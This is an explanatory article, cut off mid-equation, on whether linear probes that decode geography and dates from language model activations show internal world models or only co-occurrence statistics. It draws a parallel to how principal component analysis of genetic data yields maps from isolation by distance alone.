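# Linear probes that recover geography from language models: telling data statistics from internal models

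## What linear probes found about place and time, and what the findings might mean

Linear probing is a way to find out what information is carried by a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A researcher records the activations for a large set of inputs, then fits a weighted sum of them to some known property of each input. If the same weighted sum predicts the property for inputs not used in the fitting, the property can be read from the activations with very little further computation. Researchers have used probes to look for grammar, the state of an Othello board and the truth of statements. Since 2023, much of the debate has been about geography and history.

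A linear probe on a large language model can predict a town's latitude and longitude from its name alone, usually placing it in the right part of the world. A probe can also predict the approximate year a historical figure died from the person's name. Some researchers take this as evidence that the model has built a map and a timeline. Others answer that the names of towns in one region appear with the same words in text, so any method that gives similar vectors to names used in similar contexts will produce something shaped like a map. Population geneticists are familiar with this problem. Principal component analysis of genetic samples produces recognisable maps of where the samples came from whenever genetic similarity falls with distance, whatever history produced the pattern.

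### The parts of a probe result

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers then revise that vector one after another, and each layer can add information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that 97 percent of the place and person names in the best-known probing datasets span more than one token in Pythia, a family of small open research models. The median is three tokens. These models read from left to right, so they process the first token of a name without seeing the rest. Researchers who probe names therefore use the activation at the last token, when the model has read the whole name.

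Static word embeddings are an older kind of representation and have no layers. Each word gets one fixed vector, computed once from a large body of text. In Barenholtz's example, *sharp* has the same vector in *a sharp pain* and *a sharp suit*. GloVe and Word2Vec are the usual choices.

The raw material of a static embedding is co-occurrence: how often two words turn up near each other, compared with what chance would give. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that words $i$ and $j$ share a stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ for their separate probabilities. The standard comparison is the pointwise mutual information,

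$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive when they appear together more often. Suppose *Bergen* and *fjord* each appear in one stretch of text in 10,000. By chance, they would appear together in one stretch in 100 million. If they actually appear together in one in a million, the ratio inside the logarithm is 100. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that GloVe and Word2Vec learn only from this kind of pairwise statistic.

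Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they spread most, and so on. It uses no labels, so if the vectors for a set of city names look like a map when plotted along the first two directions, that arrangement was already a dominant feature of the vectors. A probe gives weaker evidence of this, because the researcher supplies the true coordinates and the fit can combine thousands of minor directions to match them.

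Most of this literature fits its probes by ridge regression. Put the activations of $n$ names into a matrix $A$, with one row per name and one column for each number in the activation. Put the true answers into $Y$, which has two columns for latitude and longitude or one column for a date. The probe is the weight matrix

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y,$$

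and its predictions are $\hat Y = A\hat W$. The first term is the squared error. The second is a charge for large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Without the charge, a probe with several thousand weights per coordinate could fit accidents of the sample. Researchers usually pick $\lambda$ by cross-validation: they fit the probe with some of the training names left out, and keep the value that predicts the missing ones best.

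The score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

The score is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. It is only meaningful on held-out data, which here means names the researcher did not use to fit the probe. A random split makes the test easy because nearly every test town still has neighbours in the training set.

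### Six datasets and one family of models

The disputed result comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They probed Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. For the probes, Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets containing 186,669 names in total.

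The world dataset contains towns, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The United States set adds counties, colleges and zip codes, and the New York City set comes from the city's own list of schools, churches, bridges and housing projects. The time datasets cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. To limit leakage, Gurnee and Tegmark kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split between training and test data, and did the same for all buildings in one New York complex.

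These are the held-out scores of their linear probes, 60 percent of the way up the stack of layers:

| Dataset | Names | Target | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
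| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probes score higher on bigger models for every dataset. Within each model, the score rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off. This fits earlier work on factual recall, which found that models retrieve facts about a named thing mostly in their early and middle layers.

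An $R^2$ of 0.911 leaves 8.9 percent of the variance unexplained. The square root of 0.089 is about 0.3, so the typical error is about 30 percent of the target's standard deviation. If the longitudes in the dataset had a standard deviation of 60 degrees, for example, and the score held for longitude alone, the typical error would be 18 degrees, which is more than the width of France. A probe can therefore score this high on a world scale and still locate places poorly within a country.

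Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. For the 70B model, it scored higher than the linear probe on the world data (0.926 against 0.911) but lower on the New York data (0.312 against 0.359). For the 7B model, it scored much lower on headlines (0.467 against 0.564). A weighted sum of the activations therefore recovers nearly all the information about place and time that a more complicated probe does, which is what people mean when they call the representation linear.

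The scores held up fairly well when the prompt's wording changed. Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little difference, as did hinting that the place was in New York. Scores fell when ten random tokens came before the name, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark, and when the name was in capitals. Probes also worked, though less well, on types of things left out of their training. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained the 70B probe on the world dataset without one class of place and tested it on that class, about 15 percent of all predictions fell closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place did. The figure was 11 percent when training included the class, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

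Gurnee and Tegmark also checked how prominent the geography is by refitting the probes on only the largest principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation, which measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, rose much faster than $R^2$. They concluded that the model's main directions of variation already contain the relative layout, and that the probe needs extra parameters to convert it into degrees and years.

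### How the score depends on size, and on spelling

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the world probe to much smaller models. In the Pythia family, held-out $R^2$ rose from 0.34 at 14 million parameters to 0.55 at 160 million, 0.68 at 1 billion and 0.75 at 2.8 billion. The map improved gradually with size, and even the 14-million-parameter model, which was very small by 2024 standards, gave predictions that looked something like a world map.

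Larger models have longer activations, so a probe on them has more weights, and that alone might have produced the trend. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which gives the probe more weights but no new information. Scores fell slightly.

Probe errors became more unequal across countries as models grew, as measured by the Gini coefficient, an index economists use for income inequality. Errors tended to be smaller in countries whose names appear more often in a sample of the Pythia training text, though the correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. The population of a place had no such relation to the error. The accuracy of the recovered map therefore depends at least partly on how much people have written about each country. This is expected if the geography comes from text, but it does not by itself show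 what form the geography takes inside the network.

Some of the score may also come from the spelling of the names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, counted the runs of two to four characters in each of Gurnee and Tegmark's names and trained ordinary regressors on those counts, without using a language model. The regressors reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York City. For dates, they reached 0.60 on historical figures, 0.45 on headlines and 0.16 on art and entertainment. The place scores are less surprising given that about a quarter of the names in the world dataset came with a state or province attached, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and New York names often include a borough or a street number.

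A simpler representation of this kind, given the same items and the same task, is a baseline. Garg proposes to read a probe score as the share of the remaining room that it fills:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}.$$

For the 70B model and world places, the probe closes (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 0.77, of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score. The fraction is 0.75 for the United States, 0.86 for art and entertainment, 0.58 for historical figures, 0.54 for headlines, and 0.04 for New York City. The 7B model's New York score, 0.219, is below the spelling baseline.

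Gurnee and Tegmark had interpreted the New York results differently. The largest model had the best relative performance there, and they suggested that sufficiently large models might eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. Garg's baseline gives a more mundane explanation, that larger models make better use of borough names and numbers in the string. At world scale, the original finding still holds, because the activations contain a lot of geographic information that isn't in the letters of the string.

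### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark presented a choice between "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and "a coherent model of the data generating process". They concluded in favor of the coherent model, and their abstract ended with the phrase "literal world models". The version published in 2024 is milder. In the passages that Barenholtz quotes, the alternative to superficial statistics is "a set of more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and they describe the findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

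The body of the first version was already more cautious than its abstract. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote there that high held-out accuracy does not imply that the model uses the information. They held out whole countries from the probe's training data to test whether the network might register only which country a place is in, with the probe supplying the geometry. They also looked for individual neurons that respond to location and date, and intervened on one of them. They wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that a causal world model lies behind the probe scores.

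Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, responded to the first version while it was still circulating on social media. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the word *model*, arguing that a correlation between activations and location is no substitute for a map. He wrote that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin turn up in sentences about Texas, and that researchers had extracted rough geography from text by simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. Gurnee and Tegmark cite the same line of work, but reply that it covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Marcus also pointed out that the published picture puts dozens of cities thousands of miles out in the Atlantic.

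The cities that the probe places in the Atlantic are weaker evidence against an internal map than they appear. Least-squares fitting averages over possibilities, so if an activation is equally compatible with a town in Ireland and a town in Massachusetts, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error lies between them, in the ocean. The misplaced cities show that the information is incomplete or that the probe recovers it poorly. A real but blurry internal map would produce the same errors. Marcus also credits the computer scientist Ernest Davis with the point that the recovered longitude runs from −180 to 180 with no sign that the two ends meet. Gurnee and Tegmark chose that number line as the target, so their probe cannot reveal whether the activations join up at the date line, though a probe for the sine and cosine of longitude might.

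Davis's other point is harder to answer. He suggested asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly, then checking whether the answer matches the wrong position. He was very confident that it would not, and he thought a mismatch would be evidence that the model isn't using the supposed map. The test could be questioned, since the model might hold the right position in a form that the probe misreads. But it is fair to ask for evidence that the model uses the map, and even a high probe score doesn't provide it. Within months, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment on causal use in two small models in *More than Correlation*.

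### Newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and models have changed a lot since then. The newer studies mostly address new questions rather than just repeating the old measurement at a larger scale.

Many recent models are hard to probe because they are available only through a paid interface that returns no activations. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, got round this by using commercial embedding models, which return a single vector for a whole text. They took a few texts from the early end of a period and a few from the late end, subtracted one group of vectors from the other to get a direction, and ranked the remaining texts by the cosine of their angle with it, without training a probe. The texts included State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and news articles from May 2020 to October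 2025. The method put texts in a meaningful chronological order and places in a meaningful spatial order.

The method has so few adjustable parts that the timeline is unlikely to be an artefact of the fitting. Vocabulary is a much more plausible explanation. An address from 1990 and one from 2015 mention different names, wars and programmes, so a direction from early to late vocabulary would sort speeches by date without representing time itself.

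Several studies of time have probed written years instead of names. *The Other Mind* (2025) fitted linear probes to years in ten models, including members of the Llama and Qwen families. In early layers the probes recovered the numerical size of the year on a logarithmic scale, and in deeper layers they recovered its distance from a reference date. Both were present by the final layers of the Llama models, while in the Qwen models the first faded as the second emerged. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a linear readout to the years 1990 to 2024 in three date formats and five languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. These experiments are useful, but they measure how a network arranges numbers it has just read, such as "1994". Recovering the year Dante died from the input "Dante Alighieri" is a different task, because the date has to come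 from training.

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, the most recent models on record to be probed for space. They trained the models further on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They object that earlier work tests places the model has probably read about, so they withheld whole districts from training and asked for descriptions of locations there. Models that received the location as digits in ordinary text were best at recalling the districts they had trained on. Models that received it as a continuous vector, with similar values for nearby points, did better in the withheld districts. Probes on the layers gave results consistent with a more spatial arrangement in the models that received vectors.

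Before the extra training, two of the three models scored below a baseline that returned random descriptions from the training set. Chu and colleagues infer that the original models had limited knowledge of the two cities. That is plausible, and it agrees with the poor New York scores of 2023. But the baseline has an advantage because its random descriptions are written in the style of Airbnb descriptions, and the measures reward similar wording.

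Answers to direct questions show the same drop from coarse to fine. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places. The best of them, Gemini-2.5-Pro, got the country right 96.5 percent of the time, the province 72.9 percent and the city 23.0 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1, 61.2 and 12.9 percent. Some of the drop is inevitable because there are far more cities than countries to choose from, and these models date from 2025, so today's best may well do better. A high $R^2$ over the whole world would not reveal how poorly these models identify cities.

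Researchers have also applied the method to other subjects. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) builds on Gurnee and Tegmark and fits linear models to hidden states to estimate economic statistics. Perhaps the highest spatial score comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), where a linear readout of a transformer's features for Manhattan street intersections reached a held-out $R^2$ of 0.988 for both latitude and longitude. The same readout on an untrained network with random weights reached 0.534 and 0.474, so those scores are a better baseline than zero. The researchers add that the readout does not show the network making causal use of these coordinates, and they rely on a separate experiment to argue that it does. Careful studies now distinguish between what a probe can read and what the network uses when they report a probe, a point that in 2023 was a caveat in the middle of a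 paper.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model has a map" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

The weakest claim is that location is decodable, meaning that a simple probe can read it from the activations of names it was not trained on. The evidence for this is good for world places, US places and most of the temporal datasets, even when the probe is compared with Garg's spelling baseline, but it is not good for New York City.

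A stronger claim is that the representation has the form of coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe how locations could be decodable even if this were false. Suppose the network has unrelated features for "is in France", "is in Japan", and every other country. A probe could weight each feature by the latitude or longitude of its country's centre and add up the results. It would then place every location at the centre of its country, and because so much of the variation in the world's latitudes and longitudes is between countries, the $R^2$ would be high. The geometry would be in the probe's weights, which are fitted to the labels. The same could happen with dates if the network had a separate feature for each century.

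Another claim is that the geometry came from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues argue for this mathematically. They show that if the chance of two place names appearing together depends only on the distance between the places, then vectors learned from co-occurrence will vary smoothly across the map, and a linear probe can recover the coordinates. Barenholtz tests the claim with static embeddings, which reach an $R^2$ between 0.42 and 0.59 on place coordinates and year of death. Barenholtz concludes that decoding a property is not enough to distinguish a representation of it from fixed word associations.

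The last claim is that the network uses the geometry when it produces an answer. Only an intervention can establish this. A researcher changes the activation to move a town north along the direction the probe found, then checks whether the model's answers about that town also move north. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a result of this type for written years. Replacing a small part of the activation with the corresponding part for another year shifted the verb tense in the model's output.

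| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Location or date is decodable | A probe beats simple baselines, such as spelling, on held-out names | A score no higher than the baseline, as in New York City |
| The representation has the form of coordinates | Predictions put towns in the right order inside one country, and people inside one century | Every town lands near the centre of its country, in no particular order |
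| The geometry came from text statistics | Vectors made from co-occurrence alone show the same geometry | Geometry in the network that no pattern of co-occurrence in its training text can account for |
| The model uses the geometry | Moving an activation along the recovered direction changes answers to match | Answers stay the same, or change in ways unrelated to the move |

In this dispute, an internal model is a structure inside the network that mirrors relations in the world and that the network uses to compute its answers. Many papers call it a world model. A structure must meet both conditions to count, however it arose.

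Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) carefully define the term in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They split the network in two. The first half turns an input $X$ into an activation $Z$, and the second half turns $Z$ into an output $Y$. The activation contains a world model $M$ if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps $Z$ to a simplified picture of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark's activations would meet this condition, but so would many uninteresting things, so Li and colleagues add three more. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could get the same picture directly from the input. It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could get it from the output, since otherwise the network would have to represent it to do the task. It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. In their example of a world model that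 can be decoded but isn't used, $Z$ has two parts, and the second half of the network uses only the part without the world model.

Li and colleagues use geography to warn about the word *learned*. Co-occurrence statistics already hold a rough linear model of where places are, so it would take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark had found a learned one. But when someone types "Bergen", a language model receives a few tokens, not a table of co-occurrences. If the input means those tokens, then something like Garg's spelling test is the right one, and Llama-2 passes it at the scale of the world. If the input means the whole training text, then the right comparison is a static embedding, and it is much less clear how much the language model adds.

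The "statistics" and "internal model" accounts are compatible, because the first explains where a structure came from and the second partly explains what the network does with it. Karkada and colleagues hold both views. They trace the circular arrangement of the months in activation space to the way month names co-occur, and they also write that such representations matter because the model uses their geometry as it computes. A circle of months is useful for working out which month comes five months after November, even if the circle came from word counts. The same could be true of a map. If co-occurrence turns out to explain all the geometry that probes have found, the probe score will no longer be evidence for an internal model of geography, but whether the network uses that geometry will still be an open question.

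## How principal component analysis draws a map from isolation by distance alone

Most animals and plants breed close to their birthplace, so neighbouring populations stay genetically similar while distant ones diverge. Geneticists call this pattern isolation by distance. They did not clearly show until 2008 that this pattern alone is enough to produce a map in PCA, thirty years after the first PCA maps of human genes. By then, a much bolder interpretation of those maps had become influential.

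### Reading migrations from maps

In 1978 Paolo Menozzi, Alberto Piazza and Luca Cavalli-Sforza published what they called synthetic maps of Europe. *Neolithic demic diffusion* (Barbujani, 2021) describes their method. They had frequencies for 38 alleles, or gene variants, mostly from blood groups and proteins, but no single population had data for all 38, so they mapped each allele separately and interpolated its frequency at the same 400 grid points. Then they ran a PCA on the grid points and, for each component, shaded a map of Europe by each point's score. The first three components accounted for 27, 18 and 11 percent of the variance.

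The first map showed a smooth gradient from the Near East to Britain and Scandinavia. The earliest archaeological traces of farming get younger in the same direction. In *A History and Geography of Human Genes*, a talk to forensic geneticists, Piazza put the correlation between the gradient and the dates of these traces at 90 percent. The group concluded that farming had spread across Europe because farmers moved, not only because hunter-gatherers copied their neighbours. The third map was centred north of the Black Sea, and the group connected it with nomadic herders who expanded from the steppes a few thousand years later.

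Piazza interpreted maps of other continents in the same way, attributing one African component to the spread of Bantu speakers and an Asian component that peaked in Japan to an expansion from there about 4,000 years ago. Cavalli-Sforza (1997), *Genetic and Cultural-Diversity in Europe*, linked each of the five leading patterns in Europe to its own expansion, known from archaeology, linguistics or written history.

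Simulations gave this some support. Piazza reported that different components could separate expansions the group had simulated from different times and places. This shows that expansions can produce such maps, but not what the maps would look like without an expansion. In *A problem with synthetic maps*, Sokal, Oden and Thomson (1999) argued from real and simulated data that maps interpolated this way are subject to large errors. Interpolation fills each gap with a value close to the neighbouring ones, so some of the smoothness in the maps came from the method.

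### The same shapes without an expansion

Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, ran the missing control. They simulated a square habitat of 31 by 31 populations, each of which exchanged migrants with its neighbours at a constant low rate. No population expanded or replaced another, and migration was equal in all directions. They sampled a 15 by 15 grid of these populations at 500 variable sites in the genome and ran a PCA on the data.

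The first component was a gradient across the habitat, and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was usually a saddle, with high values in two opposite corners and low values in the other two. The fourth usually had its highest or lowest values in the middle, forming a mound or a bowl. Cavalli-Sforza's maps show the same shapes.

Ten independent runs gave nearly the same set of shapes, though the angle of the first gradient varied. In four of them, it ran between north-west and south-east. Someone who mistook the runs for data from ten species on one continent, and interpreted the maps as the 1978 paper did, would have inferred that those four species shared a migration that never happened. Novembre and Stephens also found similar patterns in allele frequencies generated from a statistical model that makes nearby places similar but includes no explicit population history.

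The same difficulty arises in real data on the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. PCA maps of its genes resemble those of its human hosts. People may well have carried it with them as they migrated, but the resemblance is weak evidence for this. If genetic similarity falls with distance across the same continent in both species, PCA of each will give a gradient, a second gradient at right angles to the first, and then a saddle and a mound. The maps would look alike even if the two species had separate histories.

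### Why the components are waves

Put the genetic data into a matrix $M$ with one row for each of $n$ populations and one column for each site in the genome, and subtract the mean from each column. The scores that PCA gives to the populations depend only on

$$X = \frac{1}{n} M M^\top.$$

The entry $X_{ij}$ measures how far populations $i$ and $j$ depart from the average in the same way. The components are the eigenvectors of $X$, the vectors $v$ that $X$ only rescales ($Xv = \lambda v$). Each entry of $v$ is one population's score, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance the component explains. Different histories that produce the same $X$ therefore produce the same plot.

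Now suppose the populations are evenly spaced along a line and the similarity between two of them depends only on how far apart they are. Then $X_{ij} = k(i-j)$ for some function $k$ that is the same in both directions. Mathematicians call a matrix of this kind, with a single value along each diagonal, a Toeplitz matrix. To find its eigenvectors, ignore the ends of the line for a moment and multiply the matrix by a wave, $\cos(\theta j)$:

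$$\sum_j k(i-j)\cos(\theta j) = \cos(\theta i)\sum_d k(d)\cos(\theta d) + \sin(\theta i)\sum_d k(d)\sin(\theta d).$$

Here $d$ is the separation $i-j$. In the last sum, the terms for $d$ and $-d$ cancel because $k$ is the same in both directions. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a number,

$$\lambda(\theta) = \sum_d k(d)\cos(\theta d),$$

so the wave is an eigenvector. Nothing in this argument depends on why similarity falls with distance, or on how fast.

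If the populations form a ring, the result is exact for every wave that fits around the ring a whole number of times, because a ring has no ends. The matrix is then circulant, meaning each row is the row above it shifted by one place. On a line, the result is approximate and improves as the line gets longer. Novembre and Stephens note that when similarity falls exponentially with distance, the eigenvectors are close to a standard set of cosines that complete one half-cycle from end to end, then two, then three.

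The slow waves come first because they have the largest eigenvalues. The formula for $\lambda(\theta)$ multiplies the similarity at each separation by $\cos(\theta d)$. For a slow wave, that cosine stays near 1 over all the separations at which populations are still similar, so the sum is large. For a fast wave it soon turns negative and the terms cancel. With exponential decay, $k(d) = \rho^{|d|}$, the sum on an endless line works out as

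$$\lambda(\theta) = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-2\rho\cos\theta+\rho^2},$$

which falls steadily as the frequency rises. The slowest wave is a constant, and PCA removes it by subtracting the mean. The slowest one left is half a wave, high at one end of the line and low at the other, and on a map this is a gradient.

On a square grid, the eigenvectors are approximately products of a wave along one side and a wave along the other. The two that vary most slowly are half a wave from east to west and half a wave from north to south. Plotting each population's score on the first as its horizontal position and its score on the second as its vertical position reproduces the grid, slightly squeezed at the edges, where the cosines flatten out. These two gradients have the same eigenvalue on a square, so any rotated pair fits equally well, which is why the angle varied randomly between simulations. The saddle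 is the product of the two half-waves, and the mound is the sum of a full wave in each direction.

Researchers in other fields already knew this mathematics. JPEG image compression uses the same two-dimensional cosines because they are close to the principal components of ordinary images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Climatologists, who apply PCA to weather maps, had been debating how to interpret the resulting patterns since at least the 1980s.

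### Four sites on a line

A case with four sites is small enough to check by hand. Call the sites A, B, C and D, space them evenly, and let the similarity of two sites be 0.5 to the power of the distance between them. A is then 0.5 similar to B, 0.25 similar to C and 0.125 similar to D:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.125 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.125 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

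Subtracting the mean from the data has the same effect as taking each entry of $K$, subtracting the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adding back the mean of the whole matrix. The row means are 0.46875 for A and D and 0.5625 for B and C, and the overall mean is 0.515625. The result is

$$C = \frac{1}{64}\begin{pmatrix} 37 & -1 & -17 & -19 \\ -1 & 25 & -7 & -17 \\ -17 & -7 & 25 & -1 \\ -19 & -17 & -1 & 37 \end{pmatrix}.$$

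Now multiply $C$ by the vector (2, 1, −1, −2). The first row gives (74 − 1 + 17 + 38)/64 = 2, and the second gives (−2 + 25 + 7 + 34)/64 = 1. By symmetry the other two rows give −1 and −2. The vector comes back unchanged, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The other two components can be checked in the same way:

| Component | A | B | C | D | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
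| First | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 52% |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 29% |
| Third | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.375 | 19% |

The signs change once in the first component, twice in the second and three times in the third, as they do in waves of rising frequency. The first component puts the sites in the right order, and its squared correlation with their true positions is 0.98. The spacing is slightly off, because the component places B and C twice as far apart as the other neighboring pairs. The calculation used only a table of similarities, without any coordinates.

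The rate of decay has little effect on how closely the first component follows position. If neighbouring sites have a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the component's squared correlation with position is 0.99 and it accounts for 65 percent of the variance. If they have a similarity of 0.1, the figures are 0.96 and 37 percent. The eigenvalues therefore carry some information about how quickly similarity falls with distance, but the gradient carries almost none, and neither carries any information about why similarity falls.

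### Horseshoes

Plotting the second component against the first puts A at (2, 1), B at (1, −1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (−2, 1). The four sites, which lie on a straight line in the world, form a U in the plot.

The line bends because similarity levels off. PCA works with the distance √(2 − 2s), where s is the similarity. This distance is 1 for A and B but only 1.32 for A and D. On a straight line, A and D would be three times as far apart as A and B, so the line curves to bring its ends closer together.

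For a long line, the first component is roughly $\cos\theta$ and the second $\cos 2\theta$, where $\theta$ runs from 0 at one end to $\pi$ at the other. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the second component is approximately a function of the first and adds no new information about position. Plotting the second against the first gives a U, which statisticians call a horseshoe, and plotting the third against the first gives an S. Curves made by plotting one sinusoid against another are called Lissajous figures.

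Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the curve for points evenly spaced between 0 and 1 whose similarity falls exponentially with distance. The first component approaches $\sin(3.67(x - \tfrac12))$ and the second $\cos(6.39(x - \tfrac12))$. The sine peaks at $x = 0.93$, just before the end of the line, so the tips of the curve turn inwards. Their plot of 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005 had two horseshoes, one for each party. The order of members along them mostly agreed with published ratings of how liberal they were.

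The greenish warbler is a genetic example. It lives in a ring around the Tibetan plateau, but the two populations that meet in Siberia don't interbreed, so the habitat is effectively a line bent into a circle. Novembre and Stephens reanalysed 62 genetic markers from the species. The first component followed position along the ring and the second followed distance from its midpoint, so plotting one against the other gave a horseshoe. A biologist who didn't know the theory might have looked for a second cause that separated the middle of the range from both ends.

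More data would not have removed the extra components. In a simulated one-dimensional habitat with 50 individuals and 1,000 genetic sites, Novembre and Stephens found 12 components that were statistically significant by a standard test, all produced by the same steady local migration. A component can therefore be significant without having its own cause, which undermines the practice of attributing each map to a separate expansion.

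Time is also one-dimensional. If the similarity between historical figures depended only on the years between them, PCA would arrange them along a horseshoe in roughly chronological order, for the same reason it does so with warblers.

### A map of Europe from 1,387 genomes

The best-known genetic map comes from *Genes mirror geography within Europe* (Novembre, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which appeared in the same year as the criticism and has the same first author. The study started with 3,192 people of European descent and about 500,000 genetic sites. It kept 1,387 people and 197,146 sites after removing unreliable data, people with ancestry from several places, and many of the British and French-speaking Swiss participants, who would otherwise have dominated the sample. It used the grandparents' origins for a little over half of the remaining people and country of birth for the rest.

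The first two components gave a recognisable outline of Europe, with Spain and Portugal at one corner, Italy pointing south, and Switzerland's French, German and Italian speakers slightly apart. The squared correlation was 0.71 between the first component and latitude, and 0.72 between the second and longitude. Rotating the plot 16 degrees to line it up with a conventional map raised these to 0.77 and 0.78.

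Geography accounted for very little of the genetic variation in the 2008 data. The first component explained 0.30 percent of the variance and the second 0.15 percent. The percentages for the 1978 maps were much higher, but those maps used average frequencies for whole populations, smoothed by interpolation, which removed most of the variation between individuals. In the 2008 data, the geographic signal was tiny at any one site in the genome and became visible only when Novembre and colleagues combined nearly 200,000 sites.

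To measure how well the map could locate a person, Novembre and colleagues regressed latitude and longitude on the two components, their squares and their product. They predicted each person's origin from a regression fitted to everyone else. This step is much like a linear probe on a language model, because it uses the known coordinates only to convert an existing arrangement into degrees. But it has five inputs, while the probes on Llama-2 have thousands.

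They reported that half of the people could be placed within 310 km of their origin and 90 percent within 700 km. Those figures cover only origins with more than six people in the sample. Over all origins they are 540 km and 840 km. The supplement by Novembre and colleagues shows that they also depend on rounding each prediction to the nearest origin on a list. Everyone's true position was a single point for their country or language group, so a person assigned to the right one had an error of zero. These are the averages for origins with more than six people, each origin counting equally:

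| Method | Median error | 90% within |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction rounded to the nearest listed origin | 305 km | 700 km |
| Prediction used as it stands | 398 km | 694 km |
| Everyone placed in Austria | 1,047 km | not given |

The Austrian row is a baseline that uses no genetic information, and the genetic map does far better. The genetic map is less accurate about the exact country. On average, 34 percent of people were assigned to the right origin and 73 percent to the right broad region. None of the 14 Romanians or 10 Swedes were assigned to their own country.

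The plot also counts against a history in which Europeans formed a few separate, well-differentiated populations. In that case the leading components would have split them into clusters, and Novembre and colleagues found no such clusters. They found that genetic correlation fell with distance, as isolation by distance requires. The plot is therefore evidence about the pattern of similarity in the data, but many different processes could have produced that pattern.

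### Different histories with the same plot

*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) shows which features of history can affect a PCA plot. If we trace one place in two genomes back through the generations, the two lines of descent eventually meet in a common ancestor. The time back to that ancestor is the pair's coalescence time. A mutation appears in both genomes if it arose after the common ancestor of the whole sample but before the common ancestor of the two.

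Write $t_{ij}$ for the average coalescence time of genomes $i$ and $j$, $t_{\text{top}}$ for the time back to the common ancestor of the whole sample, and $T$ for the total length of all branches of the family tree. The chance that both genomes carry the mutation at a variable site is $(t_{\text{top}} - t_{ij})/T$. After centring, $t_{\text{top}}$ cancels, and the expected similarity is

$$\frac{\bar t_i + \bar t_j - t_{ij} - \bar t}{T},$$

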